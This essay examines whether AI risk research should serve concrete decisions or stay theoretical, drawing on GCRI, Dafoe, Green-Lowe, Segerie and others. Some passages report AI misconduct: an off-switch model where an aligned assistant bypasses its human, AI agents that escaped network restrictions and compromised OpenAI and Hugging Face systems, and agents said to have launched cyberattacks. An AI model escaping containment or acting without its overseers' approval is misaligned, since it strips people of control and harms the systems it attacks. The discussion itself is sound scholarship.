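# Should academic research on AI risk be tied to real institutions and practical decisions?

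## What the dispute is about

Research on AI risk covers the harms that AI already causes and those it might cause later, from a faulty medical prediction to human extinction. Computer scientists, philosophers, lawyers, political scientists and risk analysts work on it and disagree about where it should begin. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank that Seth Baum co-founded to study threats such as nuclear war and runaway AI, states one view most plainly. Its *Solutions & Strategy* says that researchers must address a risk "as it actually exists, not as it might ideally exist in scholarship", since a proposal that works in theory can fail once it meets constraints that its designers left out. Others reply that exploratory work supplies the concepts and experts that later decisions depend on, and that researchers who wait for an official's question give up some independence.

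### Two studies of the off switch

Decision-oriented research is meant to inform a choice that an identifiable person or body can make, such as a legislator's vote on a bill or an executive's decision to release a model. Theoretical research develops concepts, models, arguments or proofs without a particular pending decision in view. This difference in aim implies nothing about which kind is more rigorous or will eventually prove more useful. It is easiest to see in subjects that both kinds of researcher have studied, such as shutdown, the question of whether people could switch off an AI system that had started to do harm.

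The theoretical example is *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley. The paper starts from an older model in which an AI assistant can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide. Both receive a payoff of *u* if the action goes ahead and 0 if it does not. In the older model, the human knows *u* and the assistant does not. Acting at once then has an expected payoff of E[*u*], switching off gives 0, and waiting gives E[max(*u*, 0)], because the human allows good actions and stops bad ones. Waiting is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better whenever *u* could be either positive or negative, so such an assistant has no reason to disable its off switch.

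Garber and colleagues dropped the assumption that the human knows everything the assistant knows. In their example, the assistant has code to delete some files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, only the assistant knows which version the code suits, and all four combinations are equally likely. Code for the old version has a payoff of 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0. Code for the new version has a payoff of 5 on version 2.0 and −5 on version 1.0, where it crashes the machine. If the assistant always waits for the human's approval, the human does best to allow the code only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant runs old-version code without asking and waits only when it has new-version code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, the highest any pair of strategies achieves. Even an assistant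 that has exactly the same goals as a perfectly rational human will therefore sometimes bypass that human. The result holds for a single round of play in which asking the human does not lower the payoff, and it does not inform a decision that anyone in particular has to make.

The decision-oriented example concerns the people who would give the order. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, read the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies, that is, the rules a developer publishes on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a set level of danger. They scored each framework against 65 criteria that they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Ten of the twelve companies scored 50% or more for describing how they make go/no-go decisions about developing and releasing models. The texts were much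 weaker on who could overrule whom. It was often unclear who had the final say or a veto, seven companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described in any detail an executive with specific responsibility for the risk, whose duties include approving training and deployment decisions. (Deployment is the stage at which a system is in use outside the laboratory.)

Regulators have a direct use for findings like these. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish such frameworks and sets fines of up to $1 million for violating them, while the European Union's Code of Practice requires its signatories to give theirs to the EU's AI Office. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the study is limited because a company may do more or less than its documents promise.

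Research on AI systems and research on the institutions in charge of them cannot replace each other. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) distinguish technical control, which is whether anyone can in fact monitor, constrain or stop a system, from institutional control, which is whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so. Protecting people requires both, because someone must have the authority to give an order and the system must obey it. If that is right, the dispute is mostly about which kind of research should get the next researcher or grant, and whether either should wait for the other.

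Much work also falls between the two definitions. The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* sorts its field into research that clarifies the problem, research that identifies options for particular actors, and research that prescribes policy. Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive are in the first group. They serve no single pending decision, but the review considers such facts highly relevant to decisions because they determine which policies are appropriate at all. Under the definitions used here, the same forecast could be theoretical if its author had no particular choice in mind, or decision-oriented if, say, a ministry needed it to set a budget.

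### Three distinctions that people run together

Three questions about research on AI risk are easily confused: whether the work is theoretical or practical, whether the harm lies in the long term or the present, and whether the researcher works for a university or a company. An answer to one does not settle the others. They are confused because it is easy to picture the theorist as a university philosopher who writes about extinction, and the practical researcher as a company engineer who repairs a product that is hurting someone today, and these two people differ on all three questions.

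Research on long-term AI risk can be practical. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends detailed procedures for a single national effort to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Any member of staff could trigger an initial halt, longer pauses would need increasingly senior approval, and one named contact would carry out the instruction to halt. Before training resumed, the technical team would have to make its case to a board with legal authority from Congress. The research is still somewhat speculative, because no such project exists yet.

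Other research is practical and deals with present harms. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* discusses a tool from the hospital software company Epic that was supposed to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The developers trained it on data that included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. During testing, the model's input therefore included what was in effect the answer. That information isn't available on a hospital ward, where the prediction has to come before the prescription.

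Theoretical research can also address present concerns. In 2025, Baum, whose institute asks for solutions that work in practice, published a conceptual paper on how people might manipulate the ethical views that some AI systems draw from society, much as they manipulate voting schemes. Such manipulation would not require superhuman AI.

Abstract and practical work do not divide by employer either. Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) formally defines the shutdown problem as a causal diagram, running from an AI system's first decision through a human's request to the system's response. It is among the most abstract work in the field, yet Everitt worked at Google DeepMind. *Who Can Say No?* asks companies for the name of a person, a date, a number and a stop that somebody has tested, and most of its team work at Lund University and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine. Stelling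 and colleagues did their study at SaferAI, which is neither a university nor an AI developer.

The separation matters because people often mistake evidence on one question for evidence on another. If a survey found that universities publish little about deployed products, their work might still be practical, since they could be studying how a government could halt a training run. Similarly, practical research on extinction may be possible even though much of the writing about it has been speculative.

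### Two meanings of "real-world"

Both sides appeal to the real world, but they do not always mean the same thing by it. Some researchers mean harms already visible in deployment. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) uses the term this way. The study started with 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities produced between January 2020 and March 2025. Helped by a language model, the researchers selected 1,178 on safety and reliability, then searched titles and abstracts for settings such as medicine, finance and commerce and for problems such as misinformation. In this sense, research is remote from the world when it studies a model in the laboratory and ignores what happens to the people who use it. Some who hold this view add that talk of extinction distracts from present harms.

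Others take the real world to mean the politics and organisation behind a catastrophe that has not happened. GCRI's *Artificial Intelligence* describes the institute's subject as the human process of developing and governing AI, and its main worry is a future system too capable for people to control. Baum (2026), who has contributed to research on AI takeover since 2011, writes that it has long been "speculative" and "theoretical". He still works on the subject but objects to arguments from the far future, which leave many decision-makers unmoved, and would appeal to those decision-makers' own concerns instead. A question of this sort came up in Washington in June 2026. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reported that the United States now had the power and willingness to stop an advanced model from spreading, but no clear answer about who should make that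 decision or what evidence should trigger it.

Research can be real-world in one sense but not the other. The sepsis tool is real-world in the first sense but has nothing to do with catastrophe, while a study of who could halt a national AGI project is real-world only in the second. Recent events have begun to fit both. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations got past network restrictions and compromised parts of the company's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Engineers had noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July. The damage was actual and recent, but the incident also bears on the field's oldest long-term worry, and part of the failure was organisational.

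### How the field grew

Concern about AI risk began as speculation. Alan Turing, writing about machine intelligence in 1950, admitted that he had no very convincing arguments for his views and defended conjecture as a source of useful research. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines and leave human intelligence behind. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) dates more formal work to the 2000s, when a few people began to reason about future AI with the tools of decision theory. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, at first to build advanced AI safely, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford a few years later. According to Campos and Schiff in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic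 Sector*, members of the two groups traded ideas on mailing lists for more than a decade, and a wider community formed around the blog LessWrong. Only a minority of those early members had a background in technical AI research, but their vocabulary lasted. It includes "alignment", which means making a system act on the values of the people it serves, and "corrigibility", which means a system's willingness to accept correction.

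The field then attracted money and researchers because neural networks became much more capable from 2012 onward and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) reached a wide public. AI companies set up their own safety research, and more of the work became experimental. Social scientists and lawyers also joined, bringing with them the field of AI governance, which studies the laws, norms and institutions that shape how people build and use AI. Research in AI ethics had meanwhile developed separately, from computing and engineering ethics, and concentrated on discrimination, transparency and power. The two communities overlap more than their reputations suggest. At Cambridge, the Institute for Technology and Humanity covers both interests, and its *Our Research* lists one centre for risks of extinction or civilisational collapse and another for AI's effects in the near, middle and long term.

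Governments were the last to join the field, with Britain, the United States and Singapore each creating an AI safety institute. Public bodies now help set the research agenda. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) arranges research priorities by policy area and places the risk of losing control of AI alongside the assessment of its effects on users and society. Independent groups are growing too. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025*, its research team grew from 11 to 17 people over the year. Research on AI risk started on mailing lists, but officials now read it and sometimes help write it, which is a large part of why the question of whom it should serve has become pressing.

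### What the evidence can show

The evidence in this dispute is mostly indirect. The most direct test would be to compare how much harm each kind of research has prevented. Campos and Schiff explain that this test is mostly infeasible because some of the feared events lie in the future, so the people trying to prevent them get little feedback on whether their strategy works.

- Publication counts show what researchers choose to write about, but they cannot show whether anyone used it, and they miss unpublished work, which is common enough that the author of *Advanced AI Governance* put the review's coverage at 70% at best.
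- Policy documents reveal which concerns and proposals governments and companies were willing to put on paper, though seldom where an idea came from or whether officials act on it.
- An experiment on legislators or the public can isolate the effect of one message on one group, and says much less about what a body of research does to policy over many years.
- With the history of an institute or an idea one can trace the steps from a paper to a rule, but nobody can rerun that history without the paper.
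- The technical record shows which methods worked on the systems that researchers tested and what follows from a given set of assumptions; it leaves open whether future systems will fit those assumptions, a gap that Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, finds in prominent arguments that dangerous AI would be hard to switch off.

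## Arguments for research tied to decisions

GCRI's view of research follows from its view of how people reduce risks. The argument in GCRI's *Solutions & Strategy* has three premises and a conclusion:

1. What matters is how far people can reduce a risk, so a very large risk that nobody can reduce is a poor subject to work on.
2. A proposal reduces a risk only if it survives the constraints of the place where people try to carry it out.
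3. The people with the power to carry it out often do not share researchers' beliefs and values.
4. Researchers should therefore develop solutions that fit real conditions and make sense from the decision-makers' point of view.

The size of a risk still matters, because the benefit of a measure is the size of the risk multiplied by the share the measure removes. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth as much as eliminating a 2% risk of the same catastrophe. Finding out whether anyone can reduce a risk also takes research, and a danger may look hopeless only because nobody has looked for a remedy.

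The premises are about what makes a solution work. They support a conclusion about how researchers should spend their time only if those who start from a decision find more workable solutions than those who start from a concept or a model. That isn't obvious, since one person could develop an idea and another could fit it to an institution. GCRI seems to allow for this, because it describes its own role as bridging the gap between scholarship and policy. Its AI publications include a foundational analysis of how AI ethics treats nonhumans and a survey of 72 projects that were trying to build artificial general intelligence. The argument is stronger as a claim about what the field as a whole must produce than as a rule for every paper.

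### Starting from what decision-makers want

Philosophers often argue that we should prevent catastrophes because extinction would deprive humanity of thousands or even billions of years of future life. Baum (2015), in *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity*, accepts this reasoning but doubts that it moves many people. In one study he cites, people discounted lives saved 20 years from now at 25% a year and lives saved in 100 years at 8% a year. At those rates, saving one life today is worth as much as saving about 87 in 20 years or 2,200 in a century. Baum admits that none of the studies directly measured acceptance of the far-future argument, but anyone who discounts like this would give almost no weight to people living in ten thousand years.

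Baum therefore looks for other reasons to act. Most of the catastrophes he considers could happen soon, so preventing them helps people alive now. Many preventive measures also have "co-benefits", a term from climate policy for gains unrelated to the main goal, such as the money an energy-efficient building saves. Others can become part of existing routines, as when a town includes storm-surge protection in its ordinary planning. For AI, Baum suggests that worries about other technologies could lead to general technology regulation, which would provide a framework for regulating AI. After reviewing eight categories of risk, he concludes that people could probably reduce a large majority of the total risk without appealing to the far future. This is a judgement, and he leaves the calculation to future research.

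Baum gives the carbon tax as an example of research that failed to reach its audience. Economists spent decades working out the optimal rate while most of the world charged nothing, and he suggests that they might have done better to study policies that people were willing to adopt. The example shows that governments can ignore an optimal answer for a long time, but it doesn't show whether research on more acceptable policies would have cut emissions further.

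Rules can also fail because of how people react to them. Baum (2017), in *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, distinguishes extrinsic measures, which constrain AI developers or offer them incentives, from intrinsic measures, which make developers want to build beneficial systems. Extrinsic measures work better when people accept them. Dog owners mostly obey laws about cleaning up after their dogs, though the authorities rarely enforce them, whereas a ban on flag burning might lead people to burn more flags in protest. Baum relied on such analogies because there was little research on how to promote beneficial AI. He also noted a less encouraging case, in which American environmentalists favoured pollution taxes over limits partly to suit industry, but industry largely avoided the taxes too.

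Baum advises researchers to meet the people who make the decisions, learn what they are willing and able to do, and use the answers in the next round of analysis. For AI risk, those are the people who build and fund the systems. Baum had done most of this work on nuclear weapons, with diplomats and activists at the United Nations, where he gave talks but learned a good deal from private conversations. Such conversations can also rule out an idea. For example, he tried to interest insurance companies in covering global catastrophes and became fairly sure that they never would, because there was no profit in it.

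### What this approach can leave out

The measures that decision-makers already want may not be the ones that reduce the most risk. Baum concedes this for measures that require large sacrifices, such as giving up a dangerous technology. Doing without advanced AI would mean losing its help with other problems, which might make sense only to someone who gives weight to the far future. He would begin with the easy measures and keep the harder ones in reserve. This is reasonable if the easy measures remove most of the risk, but he did not calculate whether they do. An institute that judged its research by how often officials adopted it would also have a constant incentive to avoid the harder measures.

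How much this matters depends on whether decision-makers differ from researchers in their values or beliefs. A minister who cares only about living voters, but thinks AI might kill them within ten years, needs no argument about the far future to consider a halt. If the minister doesn't believe in the danger, evidence might help.

In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) applies the same approach to the dispute between researchers who worry about present AI and those who worry about future AI. He argues that the more important division is between people who develop AI for its intellectual interest and people who develop it to benefit society. He looks for work that serves both present and future concerns. For example, technical methods for preventing unintended harm might apply to AI of any period, and legal scholars who learn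 how today's systems work will be better prepared for later ones. He considers the best opportunities to be those that require no compromise from either side. These opportunities therefore give little guidance when the two aims conflict and a government or funder has to choose.

Another difficulty is that officials change their minds. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, points out that Britain held an "AI Safety Summit" in November 2023 and that by early 2025 the series had become the "AI Action Summit" in Paris. There the US vice president, JD Vance, said he hadn't come to talk about AI safety. Whittlestone, an adviser at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recommends looking for policies that also serve other political goals. Using AI to develop vaccines would appeal to a government that wants innovation and could help against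 engineered pathogens. Preparing for AI-enabled cyberattacks on infrastructure is useful whether or not one thinks AI could cause extinction. Whittlestone rejects winning support under false pretences, so the policy must actually serve the other goal.

Whittlestone also wants researchers to try to increase political interest and prepare blueprints for regulation that has no chance of passing today. These blueprints don't inform any pending decision, so a researcher who thinks about politics beyond the next election has reason to do some work that no current official wants.

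### Three researchers for every advocate

Some critics think the field already has enough research and too few people to promote it. *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025), a series of online posts by Jason Green-Lowe, makes this case. Green-Lowe, a former product safety litigator, was then executive director of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington advocacy group. He had a direct interest in the conclusion, because most of the field's institutional donors had refused to fund CAIP and the first post was partly an appeal for donations.

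Green-Lowe treats the expected value of the field's policy work as roughly *Q* × *P*, where *Q* is the quality of its ideas and *P* is the power of its advocacy. If either is close to zero, improving the other achieves almost nothing. If quality grows in proportion to the number of researchers and power in proportion to the number of advocates, the field does best to divide its people equally between research and advocacy.

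The case for having more advocates than researchers depends on how many usable ideas are already in the backlog. Suppose the backlog is worth the output of *S* researchers, and the field employs *r* researchers and *N* − *r* advocates. The product of ideas and advocates is then (*S* + *r*)(*N* − *r*), which is highest when *r* = (*N* − *S*)/2. As the backlog grows, the best number of researchers falls further below half of *N*, reaching zero when *S* = *N*.

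Green-Lowe also compares researchers to surveyors on a building site. A surveyor is worth employing if there are 1,000 builders, but if there are only two workers, both should be building. In this comparison, government action is the core task. Advocacy is one step away, drafting laws two, commenting on proposals three, and general theory four. The comparison is unfair to research in one respect, because a surveyor serves a single site, whereas company engineers, officials and advocates in several countries can all use the same paper.

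In *We're Not Advertising Enough* (2025), posted under the name Mass_Driver, Green-Lowe estimated that 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates were working on AI governance in the United States, a ratio of about 3.6 to 1. He used the websites of relevant organisations and some information from LinkedIn, and sorted staff mainly by job title. He counted researchers, fellows and policy analysts as researchers, and communications directors and government relations staff as advocates. He divided managers and support staff between the two groups, and left out government employees, most professors and people working on technical alignment.

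Some of his choices are easy to vary:

| Assumption | Researchers | Advocates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-Lowe's count | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
| Add CAIP's 10 staff, all as advocates | 202.5 | 65.75 | 3.1 |
| Add the 22 staff of Epoch AI, a forecasting institute, as researchers | 224.5 | 55.75 | 4.0 |
| Add 64 researchers at three British institutes | 266.5 | 55.75 | 4.8 |
| Researchers spend 10% of their time on advocacy, at half the effectiveness (Green-Lowe's own adjustment, rounded) | 180 | 65 | 2.8 |
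| Researchers spend 30% of their time on advocacy, at full effectiveness | 141.75 | 116.5 | 1.2 |

Researchers outnumber advocates in every row. Adding or removing organisations changes the ratio only moderately, and how researchers spend their time affects it more. The 30% in the last row is only an illustration, but a policy analyst who often briefs congressional staff would count as a full-time researcher under Green-Lowe's rules, and no one can tell from job titles how common that is.

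Green-Lowe's figure for GovAI raises a similar doubt. He gives it 32 full-time research positions, nearly twice as many as its own annual report listed on its research team at the end of 2025. The gap probably comes from fellows and from how he allocated support staff. GovAI is British, so it isn't in his American total, but he counted American groups by the same rules. He didn't publish the list of names because some organisations prefer to keep a low profile, but he offered to show it to people with a good reason to see it.

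Even an accurate ratio wouldn't show that the balance was wrong. In Allan Dafoe's field-building model, for instance, a research post also trains someone who may later advise a government.

### Orphaned policies

Green-Lowe calls a policy "orphaned" if researchers have proposed it but nobody is working out the details and putting it before the people who could adopt it. He lists eleven. One is the windfall clause, a 2020 GovAI proposal under which AI companies would commit in advance to share most of the profits from transformative AI with the rest of humanity. The proposal included brackets like those of an income tax, but five years later, as far as Green-Lowe knew, nobody had drafted the wording for a company's charter or asked a company to adopt the clause.

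Many of the orphaned policy proposals still lack answers to basic questions. A co-founder of CAIP strongly supported requiring AI developers to carry insurance, but the group never settled how much coverage to require or which harms a policy could exclude. If the rule covered global catastrophes, Baum's experience suggests that there might be no one to sell the insurance. Green-Lowe knew of no concrete estimates of what it would cost to build monitoring features into AI chips. A suggested ban on autonomous weapons lighter than 400 grams appears to take its threshold from an 1868 declaration on exploding musket balls, and has no clear technical basis.

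Advocates need correct proposals, and this list suggests that they often don't have them yet. Green-Lowe replies that almost any policy would be better than the status quo, in which companies keep building more powerful models until one of them kills us. That is persuasive only to people who already think doing nothing will probably lead to catastrophe. For everyone else, the list is better evidence for moving from general research questions to specific ones than for leaving research.

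CAIP's experience of drafting a bill supports this more modest conclusion. People who discussed the draft kept asking which government department would run the proposed regulator. CAIP learned early that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, was not a regulator and did not want to enforce AI safety rules, so it proposed a new office in the Commerce Department instead. Green-Lowe says a literature review would have missed the problem, since academic papers seldom record what an agency wants. CAIP discovered this constraint, which is the kind GCRI has in mind, by drafting a law and talking to officials.

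### Political will as the bottleneck

A year later, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie also argued for advocacy in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026). Segerie runs CeSIA, a French think tank that talks to policymakers about AI risk, and tells readers to discount the argument for that reason. He argues that companies and governments already know of useful safety measures but don't apply them, because few of the people who make or enforce policy believe in catastrophic risk. He concludes that an extra hour of persuasion would do more good than an extra hour of research, and wants at least as many advocates as researchers, perhaps three times as many. The post's figure of about 3.6 researchers per advocate is Green-Lowe's estimate, so it adds no independent support.

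There is fairly good evidence that companies neglect known measures. Anthropic received the highest score in SaferAI's ratings of company risk management, at 35%. A company that adopted every best practice already in use somewhere in the industry would score 59%, so Anthropic could gain 24 percentage points just by copying other companies. The other 41 points are for things that no rated company does well enough. Some of these may be routine in older industries, but others may need more research.

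One reader asked whether today's safety tests would still work on systems that keep learning after release. Segerie replied that they might not, but that outside evaluations and incident reports would help show when the tests stopped working. Segerie added that companies won't supply this information unless someone makes them. On this view, applying imperfect measures is a way of finding out what to advocate next.

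The evidence that policymakers are unaware of the risk is weaker. CeSIA searched 1,534 written submissions to the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI governance for exact words and found "cyber" in 518, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. Another reader used a language model to search for the idea in any wording and found that 108 submissions (7%), including ones from the African Union and South Korea's AI safety institute, raised loss of control or similar concerns. Segerie replied that losing control of AI need not mean extinction, and that only about nine submissions (0.6%) described the danger as existential.

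The single mention of "takeover" therefore mainly reflects the organisations' choice of words. Even in the corrected figures, few of them wrote about extinction, but the rest may still have known about it. Segerie describes about ten civil society groups that privately took catastrophic risk seriously but named no specific risk in their joint submission to an international consultation, because the drafters feared that officials would stop reading.

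Segerie bases the benefits of political will on estimates by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Greenblatt had estimated that the risk of an AI takeover would fall from about 45% under roughly present conditions to 7% under a strong international agreement with a slowdown. In a reply to the post, Greenblatt said that the reduction would be significantly smaller, and Segerie now gives the second figure as 19%, which lowers the relative reduction from 84% to about 58%. These numbers are one forecaster's judgement. Part of the benefit also comes from giving technical researchers time to get their work applied, so political will and research depend on each other even in this estimate.

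Segerie doesn't want research to stop and concedes that it is how the field keeps discovering dangers nobody had thought of. Some of it also helps advocates directly. In every presentation to policymakers, Segerie uses a paper on "agentic misalignment", which shows that leading models can be dangerously at odds with what people want. Segerie calls for more demonstrations like this, studies of what persuades officials, and research that could prove the post's argument wrong.

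Some evidence suggests that persuasion can work. In Canada, one employee of the campaign group ControlAI brought together members of parliament from several parties, who signed a public statement. Segerie credits this effort with a series of hearings on superintelligence, though hearings are still some way from a law. Segerie also acknowledges that Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability alarmed governments, may have raised political awareness of cyber risk more than all civil society organisations combined. But in Segerie's own meetings, officials' interest did not extend beyond cyber risk, which suggests that an event alone may not lead them to consider other dangers.

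Disagreement about the probability of catastrophe affects all of these arguments. The policy analyst Dean Ball takes superintelligence fairly seriously but fears that hasty rules will lock in mistakes. Segerie thinks the two disagree mainly because Ball considers catastrophe much less likely. If the chance of a takeover were close to 50%, a flawed law might well be worth the risk, but if it were a small fraction of that, waiting for better research would make more sense.

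Some replies favoured an approach closer to Baum's. One commenter with experience of Washington politics knew of nobody who had persuaded a political operator by describing runaway superintelligence, but had personally persuaded someone by describing a terrorist cell that used AI to make a virus. The commenter acknowledged that a law based on this fear might not cover the other dangers, and hoped its drafters would add them.

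### Research on present needs

Other critics agree that scholars should serve decision-makers but want them to start with harms and disruptions that people already face. In *Why Academic Debates About AI Mislead Lawmakers—and the Public*, Kevin Frazier, a fellow in AI and law at the University of Texas, complains that academics spend too much time on questions such as whether AI could become conscious or should be credited as a co-author. He believes that the media carry these debates into legislative hearings, and that lawmakers then either do nothing, because "AI" seems too large a subject, or pass empty laws against using AI to do things that are already illegal. Broad rules also favour large companies, which can afford to comply with them.

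Frazier wants law schools and policy institutes to study how people use AI in particular sectors, such as hiring, logistics, healthcare and education. Lawmakers need guidance on who is liable when AI causes harm in a high-risk setting, how workers can move to new jobs, and which communities gain or lose. Before proposing a new rule, researchers could check whether consumer, labour or competition law already covers the problem. Frazier would also reward academics who advise legislators, even if they publish less in journals.

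This is a clear agenda for decision-oriented research, but Frazier gives no data showing that academic speculation distracts legislators. Segerie makes almost the opposite complaint, that most decision-makers are busy with bias and deepfakes and have never had a serious conversation about catastrophe. By Segerie's count, about 40 members of the US Congress, or 7%, had publicly discussed artificial general intelligence or loss of control by mid-2026. Most legislators are therefore unlikely to be preoccupied with such scenarios, although a few members can still dominate a hearing.

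Research on liability could help both sides. Green-Lowe includes strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it wasn't careless, among his orphaned policies, and he wants someone to draft suitable language for each of the fifty states. Frazier would also want to know how courts should assign responsibility, but would fit the rules to particular uses, so that a start-up working on crop yields didn't face the same obligations as a company releasing a huge general-purpose model.

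## Arguments for theoretical research

In *AI Governance* (2020), the political scientist Allan Dafoe, then head of the Oxford group that became GovAI, argues that judging a study by whether an official, a company or a court could use its answer leaves out most of what research produces. People who want research tied to decisions usually judge studies this way.

### Answers and experts

Dafoe describes the effect of research in two stages. Research first creates assets, meaning anything that might later help someone decide well. These include technical solutions and strategic insights, but also a shared sense of the risks, competent advisers, and the reputation and contacts those advisers need to be heard. Then someone, such as an AI researcher, a chief executive, a general or a head of state, makes a decision that affects how AI turns out, and the assets improve that decision.

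Under the product model, research is valuable mainly for its written answers to specific questions. This model suits applied work on a well-defined problem, such as the search for a COVID-19 vaccine, where everyone knew what the finished product was for. Dafoe thinks researchers help keep the model popular, because a grant application is more persuasive if it promises something concrete. Under the field-building model, research is also valuable for what it does for the people involved. They become more competent, meet experts from other fields, gain authority, and train junior researchers who may later advise a government or company.

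Dafoe guesses that the written product accounts for only about 20% of the value of AI governance research, and that the other assets supply the rest. For technical safety research, he gives the product a larger share, but still less than half. If he is right, counting only the answers misses most of the value. But he doesn't show a calculation for either figure, and as the head of a research group he had reason to think well of its by-products. The estimates also date from 2020, when the field was smaller, and an extra expert probably adds less once governments can choose among hundreds.

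Jasmine Wang's career illustrates what the field-building model values. As an OpenAI intern in 2019, Wang co-wrote a report on trustworthy AI development. She later led a team at the British government's AI safety institute, then returned to OpenAI in 2025 and helped run its work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. According to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, she also coined the term "pacing" for managing the speed of AI development, and 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition that popularised it. Judging the 2019 report only by whether anyone adopted its recommendations would miss this later work, although she might have had the same career without the report.

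The field-building model doesn't favour theory in particular, because practical work trains people too. The Center for AI Policy's staff, for example, learned while drafting a bill which agencies didn't want to regulate AI. But the model does weaken the complaint that a paper was wasted because nobody used its conclusions. Dafoe says researchers may still do best to aim for good papers, even if most of the value comes from something else. He compares this to government funding of basic research, where officials award grants mainly on scientific merit but justify the spending by the expertise, trained people and new businesses it brings the country.

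### The attempt to control nuclear weapons

Dafoe predicts that any plan for the international control of AI written many years in advance will almost certainly fail, because too much depends on which governments are involved, what dangers they perceive and which parts of AI development anyone can control. He still thinks researchers should try to write such plans, because in doing so they learn things they can apply to whatever situation arises.

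Dafoe uses nuclear weapons as an example. In 1913 the novelist H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs and how they might affect world politics. Dafoe argues that this helped the physicist Leo Szilard and others see in advance that avoiding a catastrophic arms race would require global control of the weapons. But this general idea was only a beginning. When governments took up the problem in 1945 and 1946, the outcome depended on bargaining between the United States and the Soviet Union over everything from Eastern Europe to the bomb itself. It also depended on espionage, the technical details of building atomic weapons, business interest in nuclear energy and the rules of the new United Nations.

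It also depended on a few individuals. The most serious plan for control, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, needed the technical brilliance of scientists such as Vannevar Bush and Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves, the former head of the American bomb project, almost stopped it. He had also encouraged American officials to believe that their country would keep its nuclear monopoly for a long time, which he could do because he controlled the information about the weapons and the world's nuclear supplies. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American proposal to the United Nations, then distorted the plan and argued for it poorly, in Dafoe's judgement. Dafoe concludes that the world needs experts on many subjects who can adapt their knowledge to the negotiation at hand and whom the people in power already trust.

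This history gives some support to each side. Speculation three decades in advance pointed people towards the right general problem, though Szilard might have reached the same view without Wells. The people who wrote the plan needed detailed knowledge of bombs, and those who had to get it adopted needed to know how particular governments worked, which is close to what GCRI asks of researchers. But the example doesn't show that better experts would have saved the plan. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist whose research helped make modern AI possible, blames the plan's failure on a race that neither country would leave first. If he is right, better advisers might have produced a better plan that still failed.

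### Whether AI governance now needs written answers

Dafoe qualifies his argument in a footnote, writing that the product model becomes more appropriate as a governance problem becomes clearer and more urgent and requires a written solution. His extreme case is drafting the constitution of an important new institution, although even there the experts' unwritten knowledge matters.

The problem is clearly more urgent than it was in 2020. In September 2026, Bengio told the UN Security Council that AI agents had escaped their containment and launched coordinated cyberattacks (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). The following month, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026) reported on an open letter that called for an international AI regulator and for companies to make AI breaches public. The AI Futures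 Project, a group known for predicting when advanced AI will arrive, has also started to write policy. It published tentative proposals for American regulation in August, and one of its members testified to a Senate subcommittee in September.

A problem can be urgent but still too unclear for anyone to write down the answer, though some current problems are clear enough. Joe Benton, in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), points out that companies that agreed to joint restraints would risk antitrust liability. A lawyer could draft an exemption now, and a legislature could vote on it. Benton also wants stricter rules for reporting accidents and near misses, and minimum standards for companies' safety frameworks. Someone has to choose the thresholds, deadlines and penalties for these, so a good written answer would be very useful.

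An international regulator is much less defined. Its designers would have to decide which countries belonged, what inspectors could see and what would happen to a country that refused inspection. As in 1946, the answers depend on negotiations that have not yet happened. Dafoe's condition therefore holds for several national rules but only partly for international control, where an expert who can adapt may still be more useful than a finished plan.

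### Dangers that have not happened yet

Nobody can collect data on a catastrophe before it happens, so people who want to prevent the first one have to rely partly on theory. Theory can also come first for more ordinary harms. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, describe how governments usually come to regulate a harmful product. Someone notices or theorises about a possible harm, and researchers establish what causes it before anyone proposes solutions and tests whether they are practical. Researchers can use a theory at the start of this process to decide what to look for.

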